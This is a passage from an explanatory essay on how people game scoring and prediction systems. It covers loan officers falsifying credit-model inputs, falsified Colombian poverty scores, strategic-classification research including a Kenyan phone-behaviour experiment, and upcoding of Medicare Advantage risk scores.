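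They also report that the first rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. This suggests that the prediction was informative when the officer first entered the data, and that the later editing added no information.

Counting attempts will miss some falsification. Officers who had used the system heavily in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often. Berg and colleagues suspect that these officers had learned from experience which changes would work and so needed fewer attempts. Some may have entered a false figure on the first attempt. If many had done so, first ratings should have clustered at the cut-off. A test found no such clustering, but its margins of error are wide.

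We also can't tell from default rates what the officers were thinking. Living costs are partly estimated, and an officer who tries three defensible figures and keeps the one that passes has not exactly lied. The bank still gets a biased rating, because the officer keeps the most flattering estimate whenever it matters. The drop from €23,000 to €10,000 is harder to excuse this way.

All these figures come from the 2013 working paper, which had not been peer reviewed. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later journal article, reaches the same conclusion from almost a quarter of a million applications. It also finds that manipulation was widespread among loan officers, and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced return on equity (profit as a share of the owners'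 capital) by 1.5 percentage points. That seems a lot, since only about 2% of all applications moved from fail to pass in the 2013 figures. Part of the reason is probably that a bank's equity is small compared with its loans, so even a modest loss on lending is large relative to equity.

### What happens when banks pay for volume

Everyone at the European bank worked under the same bonus rules throughout, so the study has no comparison between officers with a volume bonus and officers without one. A pilot scheme that began in January 2005 at one of the largest US commercial banks allows that comparison. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines more than 30,000 small-business loan applications from the two years around the start of the pilot.

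The bank moved about half of its small-business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula weighted the amount lent at 50%, and the number of loans and the speed of decisions at 25% each. Officers became ineligible for the pilot if later reviews found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of their approvals. Officers joined the pilot or stayed on a fixed salary depending on which of two personnel databases, left over from a merger, held their records. This assignment wasn't random, but the two groups' applications and loans did not differ significantly in the year before the pilot.

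Management wanted the officers to find new customers, but the number of applications did not increase. Instead, the officers made 31% more loans from much the same applications, and the loans were 15% larger. The approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper than before, but their default rate rose by 24%, according to the 2017 revision of the study. The first circulated version, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), reported a 28% increase and estimated that about 10% of the loans made under the scheme would probably lose money.

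Officers at this bank interviewed applicants and had considerable freedom in judging them. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers paid by volume overlooked unfavourable information that no form recorded, and let through applications that looked good on paper. The incentive affected the officers' judgement without requiring anyone to alter an entry.

The bonus still damaged the predictions. Outside credit scores predicted default well for loans made by officers on fixed salaries, but stopped doing so for loans made by officers on the bonus. The same happened with a more elaborate default model that Agarwal and Ben-David estimated. That model kept working for loans of a normal size but failed for loans larger than those in the data used to build it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closer to extremal Goodhart than to adversarial Goodhart, since the officers had no need to game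 the model and the bonus rewarded large loans, which were rare in the model's data.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) had more control over the conditions. They paid experienced Indian loan officers to judge real applications from the files of a large Indian bank, and collected more than 14,000 decisions. Each pay scheme set three amounts: one for approving a loan that performed, one for approving a loan that defaulted and one for declining. Volume pay rewarded officers for every loan they approved, even if it defaulted. Another scheme rewarded only approved loans that performed, and a stricter one also penalised defaults.

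Compared with the milder scheme, volume pay lowered the profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. The stricter scheme raised profit by up to 3.5% of the median loan size and reduced lending only a little. It worked less well when officers had to wait three months for their money, because their effort in examining applications fell by 5% to 14%. Cole and colleagues could measure this effort partly because officers had to pay to see some sections of a file. Real banks face a delay longer than three months, because borrowers may take years to default.

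The officers also gave each application a risk rating. Nobody's pay depended on these ratings, but officers paid by volume rated loans as safer by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They were more generous about the borrower's character, which is subjective, and about whether income covered the interest, which is much less so. Cole and colleagues suggest that people dislike thinking of a loan they want to approve as a bad one, so they adjust their beliefs. If so, some inflated ratings are sincere, and threats of punishment would do little to prevent them. The ratings still predicted default within each pay scheme. But if a bank compared two branches on different schemes, the branch with the worse loans could report the lower risk.

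Loan officers with more authority don't always produce worse ratings. Many Chinese banks delegated authority to individual loan officers in 2002 and 2003. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) found that internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better after this reform, which they treat as a change in officers' incentive to gather information.

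### Inputs that are harder to change

Berg and colleagues conclude in their 2020 article that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust procedures for detecting false data. The European bank they studied already had most of what it needed for detection. It could have searched its one complete log for applications that passed only after someone had lowered the debt figures, and asked the officers to explain. This would probably have worked best before officers heard about it, because afterwards they could work out the necessary figures elsewhere and enter them the first time.

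A bank can also rely more on data that its officers cannot edit. Officers in the European study made about 4% fewer scoring attempts for customers who already had an account or loan with the bank, other things being equal. Berg and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight of past account activity in those customers' ratings.

Loan officers can't change a customer's account activity, but the customer can. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) quotes a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank, who explained that customers had realised they could raise their loan limit by using their accounts often. The bank responded by limiting how much its internal score counts. The final score now takes 85% from a credit bureau and only 15% from the internal score, and the bank separately checks what the customer can afford. If both scores run from 0 to 100, a customer who raises the internal score by 20 points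 gains only 3 points overall. The drawback is that an honest customer's record with the bank counts for just as little. The interview gives no default rates, so it's unclear whether the bank's predictions improved.

### A second person with the opposite incentive

Many banks keep the volume bonus and employ someone else to make the case against risky loans. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank from February 2008 to September 2011. The bank paid loan officers for volume, but riskier applications also needed approval from a risk manager on a fixed salary. When too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed the risk managers, not the loan officers.

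The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to the applicants. They read the documents, contacted the loan officer by email or telephone, and decided whether to approve the loan. In one of Berg's examples, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed renovation, and the application left out the cost. The loan officer had an incentive to overlook this, but the risk manager rejected the loan.

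As in the consumer-loan study, a rule change makes it possible to estimate the effect. Until April 2009, only loans for more than the value of the property needed a risk manager's approval. From May 2009, the bank also required it for some smaller loans to borrowers with weaker ratings. In the newly covered groups, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% relative to unaffected groups. A gradual economic recovery is an unlikely explanation, because default rates in the two sets of groups had moved in parallel before May 2009 and the fall came suddenly at that point.

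Among loans for between 90% and 100% of the property's value, the new cutoff required approval for borrowers rated 6 but not for those rated 5. Borrowers rated 6 were riskier according to the bank's model, but only 2.54% of them defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. After adjusting for how risk rises from one rating to the next, Berg estimates that a risk manager's involvement lowers a default rate of 4.36% by 2.8 percentage points.

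Loan officers who wanted to avoid the risk manager could try to edit an application until it no longer needed approval. Berg had a record of their first entries, and using it to correct for these edits lowered the estimated effect from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. Some officers apparently did avoid review this way, but too few to explain the result.

Rejecting applicants can reduce defaults, but it helps a bank only if the rejected loans would have lost money. The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of all those applicants would have defaulted, and only 2.5% of the accepted ones did, the rejected fifth would have had a default rate of 15%, since 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. Berg uses this 15% figure, but his formula assumes that the bank rejected a third of applications, which gives 10%. Over two years, these rates amount to between 5% and 7.5% of the rejected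 loans defaulting annually. The bank expected to recover about 69% of a loan of this kind after a default, so it would have lost roughly 1.6% to 2.3% of the money each year, against an average margin of about 1%. Berg's conclusion that the rejected loans would have lost money therefore seems to hold with either default rate, though the lower one supports it less strongly.

Berg attributes the effect to the opposing incentives rather than to risk managers' greater experience, because the effect was about the same whether the loan officer was experienced or inexperienced. Risk managers' own incentives are biased toward rejection. Like the judge who fears newspaper coverage, a risk manager is blamed for a default but hears nothing about a good customer who went elsewhere. The bank limited this bias through an implicit commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications.

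Review can also change the ratings that loan officers propose. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that small-business loan officers inflated their proposed ratings when someone else had to approve them. The reviewers expected this and partly reversed it, so the final ratings were better than the proposed ones.

### When the bank gains from a low estimate

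In all these cases the bank wanted accurate predictions, because it bore the losses when borrowers defaulted. Its interests are less clear when a regulator relies on the same predictions. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with the owners' money, or *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors have to. Under model-based regulation, a bank's own estimates of default risk help determine how much capital it needs. A lower estimate reduces the requirement, so the bank can lend more with the same capital. The bank is then in much the same position as the loan officer, because it supplies the figures used to determine whether it passes.

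Regulators introduced this model-based approach to make capital requirements more sensitive to risk. Germany adopted it in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig could study its effect on credit risk measurement loan by loan in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2015). They found that the default estimates banks used for regulation were systematically too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For a group of loans with a true default rate of 2.25%, an error of 0.75 points would mean that the bank had failed to predict a third of the defaults. They also found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates.

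A bank's estimate might be too low because the bank built its model honestly on data from years when few borrowers defaulted. The loan officers' motives were visible because a log recorded each change and the rating that followed. A regulator who sees only a bank's finished risk model cannot tell how many alternatives the bank tried first, and most of the bank's many choices about data and methods are defensible taken one at a time. Comparing banks could help distinguish gaming from honest mistakes, which should be about as common at banks with plenty of capital as at banks that are short of it. Gaming should produce the lowest estimates where capital is scarcest.

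## Poverty scores in Colombia and Kenya

In Colombia in the late 1990s, people working for local governments seem to have falsified poverty scores on a much larger scale than the loan officers who, to earn bonuses, re-entered figures until an application passed. The households being scored also benefited, because a family with a low enough score could get subsidised health insurance. A family that owed its insurance to the town hall might then vote for the mayor's party.

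Colombia's government introduced the score in the early 1990s, while rapidly increasing its social spending. Household income is hard to observe in developing countries, so the government used a proxy. Interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire about each household's utilities, housing, members and education, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The system is called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection". In cities, families with a score of 47 or less usually qualified for benefits.

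The central government, as the operator, wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers on its own schedule. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) traces how local politicians came to exploit this arrangement. The details below come from the working paper of the same title (Camacho and Conover, 2010), which covers about 18 million people in 785 municipalities between 1994 and 2003.

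### Before and after officials learned the formula

At first, many Colombians thought that anyone who had been interviewed would qualify. Local politicians could therefore please voters just by sending out interviewers. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since the answers may have been honest.

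Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped abruptly just above 47 points, and this drop grew until 2003. The surges in interviews before elections disappeared.

Releasing the formula made it much easier to work out which answers would produce a passing score. Over the same years, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave officials more reason to provide low scores. Camacho and Conover include both changes in their explanation, but the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

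### How the false surveys came to light

Camacho and Conover checked whether the cluster of scores below the cut-off of 47 had an innocent cause. They found no jump at 47 across the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, which suggests that the formula itself did not produce the cluster. A recession in 1999, when the economy shrank by 4.2%, could have made more families poor. But when they applied the formula to separate national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had no benefits to gain, the distribution of scores was smooth at 47 in all three.

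A recession or better targeting of poor families would lower scores generally, but would not explain a sudden drop at exactly 47. Better targeting also seems unlikely because, apart from the election surges, the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not significantly poorer.

These comparisons show that many scores were false, but not which ones. To find suspicious records, Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities where, in a single month, an unusually high share of families had the same values on all four components of the score. They found about 415,000 people in such families. Of these people, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997.

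One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Their forms also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person, so it is unlikely that the residents had each decided to lie.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. Whoever falsified the records had usually changed or invented answers and let the software produce the score, so an audit that only checked the arithmetic would have passed nearly all of these records. The exceptions included some people in four municipalities whose whole-number scores could not have come from the formula.

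Some households cheated on their own. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding assets and even borrowing and lending children. These lies could lower scores, but they would not easily explain why the drop at 47 appeared just after officials received the formula.

### Votes, and the size of the problem

If politicians were trading low scores for votes, they should have done so most where a few votes could decide an election. Camacho and Conover measured the drop at 47 in each municipality during the six months before the elections of 1997, 2000 and 2003, and compared it with how close the previous mayoral race had been. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the drop was 0.18 standard deviations larger. They found no such relationship in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier, so a permanent difference between municipalities is a less likely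 explanation.

Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later. Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller drops, by about 0.04 standard deviations in one version of the test. Camacho and Conover treat this as suggestive evidence that scrutiny discourages cheating.

By a rough estimate, three million people in Colombia had their scores changed, out of a population of about 40 million. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

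How much harm this did depends on who benefited. In 1993, people with a score of 47 had an average monthly income of $49, adjusted for local prices, compared with $36 for people scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring 75 or more. A family a few points above the cut-off was still poor, and Camacho and Conover accept that lowering its score would have done some good if the family was in need. But if political connections determined whose scores fell, the money probably did less good than it would have for families who qualified honestly.

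### Choosing weights when people will respond

SISBEN's designers chose a formula to identify the poor. *Strategic classification* is the study of how to choose such a formula when people will change their answers in response. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) describe the standard model in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*. An operator trains a rule on unmanipulated data and starts using it, and the people being scored can then change their features with some effort or expense. The operator wants the rule to be accurate on the changed features. With a yes-or-no rule, the changed scores bunch at the cut-off.

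The calculation is simpler if the benefit rises smoothly with the score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a linear rule that pays α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where the x's are a person's features and the β's are their weights. Moving a feature by a distance d costs the person ½cd², so each further step costs more than the last. If one feature can change without affecting the cost of changing another, the person's best response is

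new feature = honest feature + β / c.

Changing the feature by one more unit earns a person β and costs them c times the distance they have already moved it. They stop when the gain equals the cost, so people make the largest changes to features that carry a large weight or cost little to change.

Suppose an aid agency scores households on a lack of belongings (x₁) and on poor housing (x₂). Both are measured in points above or below average, with a variance of 1, and they are unrelated. A household's need, in dollars above or below average, is 3x₁ + 2x₂. Half the households never game the score. For the other half, c is 1 for belongings, because they can hide a television, and 10 for housing, because the interviewer can see the walls.

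If the agency uses weights of 3 and 2, a gaming household exaggerates its lack of belongings by 3 / 1 = 3 points and its poor housing by 2 / 10 = 0.2 points. Its payment rises by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = $9.40. This makes the average payment $4.70 too high, so the agency cuts every payment by that amount, which leaves gaming households with $4.70 too much and honest ones with $4.70 too little.

The gaming households have also spent the equivalent of $4.70 on faking, so they end up no better off than if nobody had gamed, while the honest households have lost $4.70. If every household gamed equally well, the cut would correct every payment, and the original weights would stay accurate despite the wasted effort. Gaming makes this prediction less accurate because some people are better at it than others.

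The agency can reduce the error by choosing different weights. The table shows the average squared error in payments after the agency has adjusted for the average inflation.

| Weights on belongings and housing | Error from neglecting real differences in need | Error from unequal gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 0 and 2 | 9.0 | 0.04 | 9.0 |
| 1.4 and 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

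The last row has the best weights, to one decimal place. Belongings predict need better than housing does, but they get the smaller weight because they are much easier to fake. Dropping them would be a mistake, since a partly gamed feature still contains information about need.

Many operators wait for gaming and then retrain the model on the new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, using numbers that made gaming very damaging. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining produced a rule with an error of 1.9 on the gamed data, but its error in use was about 1,500 because people responded to the new weights. The next retraining returned almost to the original rule, and the process had not settled after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated the responses had an error of about 7 both on honest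 data and in use.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports a similar simulation in which the operator kept the data from every previous round. The error fell to 8.4 by the second retraining and eventually came close to that of the anticipating rule. A real lender using this approach would still have made two rounds of very bad loans first.

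### Paying Kenyans to use their phones differently

To choose weights this way, an operator needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to measure this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in the city.

The researchers modelled the experiment on phone apps that offer small loans in Kenya and set credit limits partly by how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented them from lending money, so they paid participants according to other predictions, such as whether a person had a high income or did well on an intelligence test.

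Participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts, battery use and the apps they opened. It did not record what people said or wrote. Each Wednesday the app offered a new "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. Participants received their earnings by mobile money.

In some weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, so these weeks showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. A few rates were negative, so some participants lost money by making calls or sending texts.

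Under the best-response formula, the cost of changing a behaviour, c, is the payment rate, β, divided by how much more of the behaviour people did when paid. The estimated c for outgoing calls was 0.48, so a payment of one cent per call produced about two extra calls a week. For outgoing texts, c was 0.035, so one cent per text produced about 29 extra texts a week. A simpler comparison gave about 25 extra texts, with a standard error of 16, so the exact figure is uncertain.

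Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls easier than incoming ones. Averages, such as the mean length of a call, were very hard to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

Participants had only a week to learn how to game a rule, so the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective tricks and discussed ways of changing phone use with each participant at the start. Borrowers with months to experiment might still find cheaper methods, in which case the measured costs are too high.

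### The standard rule and the robust rule

In the last stage, the app offered participants rewards for using their phones like a certain kind of person, such as up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using them like someone with a high income. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule, trained on normal behaviour, or a robust rule that also accounted for how hard it is to change behaviour. Each rule used at most three features so that people could understand it on a small screen.

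They also varied what participants knew. Some saw only the target and the possible reward. Others saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn.

For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. The robust rule lowered the amount per outgoing call only slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the penalty per outgoing text to 0.11 cents. It replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which were harder to change.

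The researchers judged each rule by the gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual income or other characteristic. The table gives the root mean squared error across all the targets. This measures the typical size of the gap, with large errors counting more heavily.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
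| Participants did not know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants knew the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when published, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. Switching to the robust rule therefore removed 59% of the accuracy loss from publishing, with a standard error of 19 percentage points.

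For the income challenge alone, the published robust rule also had a lower error, $3.48 compared with $3.68. But each figure comes from only 74 to 90 weeks of individual data, so the difference could be due to chance.

All the rules predicted poorly, even without gaming. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence in this fairly uniform group, so most of the error in the table did not come from gaming. Participants also gamed the published standard rule much less than expected. The researchers' model had predicted an error of $7.78 for it, but the actual error was $4.64. The prediction for the published robust rule, $4.02, was much closer to that rule's actual error. The experiment therefore supports the robust approach, but the model behind it can badly overestimate how much gaming increases a standard rule's error.

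### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Participants who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. Those who had to look like high earners without seeing the formula made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts a week. Both changes would have lowered their reward under the standard rule, though neither is statistically clear. Across all the challenges, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, compared with 39% when they could not. Secrecy kept the standard rule's error within about 3% of what it would have been if behaviour had not changed.

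Secrecy protects a model only until someone works out its rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to generate data on how a phone lender approved loans. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A lender that relies on secrecy may get no warning, because its model performs well until the fraud happens.

Secrecy also harms honest people, who cannot easily tell whether a decision about them is mistaken. The European Union's data-protection law limits this secrecy by requiring operators to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

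Keeping a formula secret may not prevent gaming, because people can guess from the questions which answers will count against them, even without knowing the weights. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in Indonesia by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, who added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census used to identify the poor. In a follow-up survey, people then under-reported owning one by 16%.

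After its experience with the first formula, Colombia switched in 2003 to a new questionnaire with a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover expected these changes to help, but they also cite a 2008 study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documented manipulation by individuals in the new system. Hiding the weights makes it harder for an official to manufacture a passing score of exactly 47, but does much less to stop a household from hiding a television.

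Before publishing its formula, an operator can estimate how much publication would increase prediction error. It needs to measure how easily people change each feature, which it can do without disclosing which features the formula uses. In the 2020 version of the Kenya study, this method predicted an increase of no more than 4% of the standard rule's error, while the experiment found about 8%. The estimate was too low but close enough to show that publishing would not ruin the predictions.

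Because measuring the costs with paid experiments is expensive, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also tried hypothetical survey questions, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The answers put the cost of sending more texts at 3.8, compared with a measured 0.035, and made most behaviours look about equally hard to change. A published income rule based on these answers still had a predicted error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the survey-based rule was no better than the standard one. These figures are the model's predictions, and nobody has yet tested the survey-based rules on participants.

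### When a response is a real improvement

Unlike the responses described so far, some responses to a formula improve what it is meant to measure. A student who studies harder for an exam gets a higher mark and also learns more. The 2020 version of the Kenya study gives this example and cites the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on such productive responses. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover features that affect the outcome itself. If applied to the exam, the method could reduce the weight on material that students can easily learn, even if the school wants them to learn it.

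It is sometimes hard to tell gaming from real improvement. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of a larger digital loan was among the top five reasons people gave for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. People who leave their money there may be safer borrowers, and the lender has encouraged a useful habit. But if someone borrows the money from a cousin for a week, the lender learns nothing about their ability to repay. The balance looks the same in both cases on the day the app checks it. An operator could separate them by checking the balance over several months, which would make savings harder to fake with borrowed money without asking more of genuine savers.

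Poverty scores create the opposite problem, because a family can lose its benefits by making a real improvement. Housing deserved a large weight in the aid agency's formula because it was hard to fake. But a family can raise its score for poor housing without lying, by leaving a leaking roof unrepaired. The agency's record is then accurate, but the family may be worse off than if it had lied. An agency that cares about living conditions should therefore consider what a feature discourages families from doing, as well as how easily they can fake it.

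Changes in behaviour can even make predictions more accurate, if the people an operator wants to reach can make those changes more easily than others can. Some welfare programmes rely on this by making applicants go through a tedious process, in the hope that only people who need the money will bother. Björkegren and colleagues note that in such cases their method tends to put more weight on a feature that people can change. In Colombia, such changes would not have made the scores more accurate if the easiest way to lower a score was to know somebody in the town hall.

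Levanon and Rosenfeld also consider people who want an accurate prediction. Someone using a shopping site usually wants it to recommend clothes they will like, so they have no reason to mislead it about their taste. In one of their models, each person has an imperfect idea of the correct prediction about themselves and adjusts their features to help the system reach it. Incentives count as aligned if some rule is at least as accurate on the adjusted features as the best rule would be on the original ones. The operator then benefits from explaining its rule clearly, because people who understand the rule can correct its mistakes more effectively.

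The experiments used synthetic data and a fashion dataset with simulated responses, so they do not show how real shoppers would behave. The assumption also fits public benefits badly, since most families would accept free health insurance whatever their true score. Lending falls in between, because a borrower who would be ruined by a default has some reason to want an accurate estimate of their risk, while one who plans not to repay has none.

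## Medicare risk scores and the insurers paid by them

Private insurers in Medicare Advantage want high scores, unlike the families and mayors in Colombia, who wanted low ones. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Members can instead join a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and covers their care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that about 34.9 million people, or 55% of those eligible, were in these plans in 2025. MedPAC projects that the plans will receive $615 billion in 2026.

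If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they could make money by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore multiplies a base rate by each member's *risk score*, a prediction of the person's medical costs relative to those of the average person in traditional Medicare. The score depends on age, sex, a few other personal details, and the diagnoses the insurer submitted for the previous year. CMS is the operator, the patient is the scored person, and the insurer is the user who enters data and receives the payment.

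MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. Medicare pays his insurer $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, and a diagnosis of diabetes without complications adds $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also submits a diagnosis of vascular disease, it receives another $3,620, which raises the payment by 45% to $11,630, even if nobody treats the disease that year.

### A formula fitted on incomplete records

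CMS uses the records and costs of people in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each diagnosis adds to a person's expected costs. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, so they gain little from recording every diagnosis and leave some out. CMS then applies the resulting formula to private plans, where an added diagnosis can raise what Medicare pays the insurer.

This can cause overpayment even if nobody records anything false. Suppose 1,000 people in traditional Medicare cost $8,000 a year each, plus $3,000 for each of the 200 who have a certain disease, for a total of $8.6 million. Doctors record the disease for only 100 of the 200. The people with a recorded disease cost $11,000 each, and the other 900 cost $8,333 on average, because 100 of them have the disease too. A formula fitted on these records pays $8,333 for everyone and another $2,667 for each recorded case,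 which adds up to the correct $8.6 million.

Now a private insurer takes over the same 1,000 people and records all 200 cases. It receives about $8.87 million for people who cost $8.6 million, or $267 too much per person. Every entry is true, and the insurer's records are more complete than the ones they replaced. The overpayment occurs because the formula is accurate only for records with the same gaps as those CMS used to fit it. Unlike the European bank's credit model, which seems to have worked well until loan officers falsified its inputs, Medicare's formula can overpay even on accurate inputs. False diagnoses add to the error.

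### Heavier coding or sicker patients

Private plans could have higher average scores just because sicker people join them. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by looking at how average scores in a county changed as private plans gained market share. (Upcoding means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise a payment.) When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the mix of patients in each programme may change, but the county's population does not get sicker. Its average score should therefore stay the same, unless people get higher scores in private plans than they would in traditional Medicare.

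Suppose private plans score everyone 10% higher than traditional Medicare does, and a county's average score would be 1.00 if everyone were in traditional Medicare. When the private plans' share of the county rises from 20% to 40%, the average rises from 1.02 to 1.04. Dividing the 0.02 rise in the average by the 0.20 rise in share gives 0.10, which is the 10% difference in scoring. The result is about the same whether the people who switched were healthy or sick. The method would overstate the difference if people were getting sicker in the counties where private plans were growing.

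Geruso and Layton find that the same person's score is 6% to 16% higher in a private plan, and that coding is heavier where insurers and doctors are more closely integrated. Their explanation is that the insurer wants the diagnosis but relies on a doctor to record it, and an independent doctor may have little reason to do so.

A 2025 working paper by David Meyers and colleagues, which MedPAC cites, supports the same conclusion. After a primary care doctor joined a corporate practice, the risk scores of the doctor's Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. The patients did not use correspondingly more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise, so they are unlikely to have become that much sicker.

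### How much Medicare overpays

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion (14%) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Heavier coding adds $22 billion, and *favourable selection* adds $57 billion. Favourable selection is the tendency of people who cost less than their scores predict, for example because they seldom go to the doctor, to join private plans. (The two amounts exceed $76 billion because MedPAC estimates that, without them, the plans would cost $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.) Selection is a real error in the predictions, and an insurer can benefit from it without changing any records.

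To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that people of the same age and sex, with the same Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (such as living in a nursing home), are on average equally sick in private plans and traditional Medicare. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this measure, private plans' scores were 17% too high in 2023 and will be about 10% too high in 2026. CMS reduces all these scores by 5.9%, which will leave them about 4% too high in 2026.

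Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. Two academic studies from 2025 that MedPAC reviews found much larger differences for 2021, of 17.4% and 18.6%. CMS has revised the formula since 2021, so those studies don't show what the difference is now, but they make it unlikely that it was always small.

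MedPAC accepts that private plans' scores are higher partly because the plans keep more complete records. This common defence of the scores is a good answer to an accusation of fraud, but it doesn't show that the payments are right. True diagnoses also cause overpayment if doctors in traditional Medicare leave them out, as in the example of the 1,000 patients.

Insurers can also argue that they detect disease earlier. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, which used laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, though diabetes was. Another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare, and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often. Better detection could explain part of this, since it would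 increase recorded cases without changing how many people are ill. But if the purpose is early treatment, patients should be treated after they are diagnosed, and often they are not.

Members of private plans have little reason to object to an extra diagnosis, since some of the extra payment it brings goes toward benefits such as dental care or lower premiums. MedPAC illustrates this with two plans that cover the same people and would each provide standard care for $900 a month. One has an average risk score of 0.97, while the other records more diagnoses and has an average of 1.03. Under the payment rules, the first can offer $15 a month in extra benefits and the second $52. An insurer that records fewer diagnoses is therefore likely to lose customers to one that records more. MedPAC estimates that the overpayments raise premiums for everyone in Medicare by about $175 a year.

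### How insurers find more diagnoses

In a *chart review*, an insurer pays nurses or medical assistants to search medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not report. Medicare allows this if the record supports the diagnosis. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses reported only through chart reviews brought insurers $24 billion in 2023.

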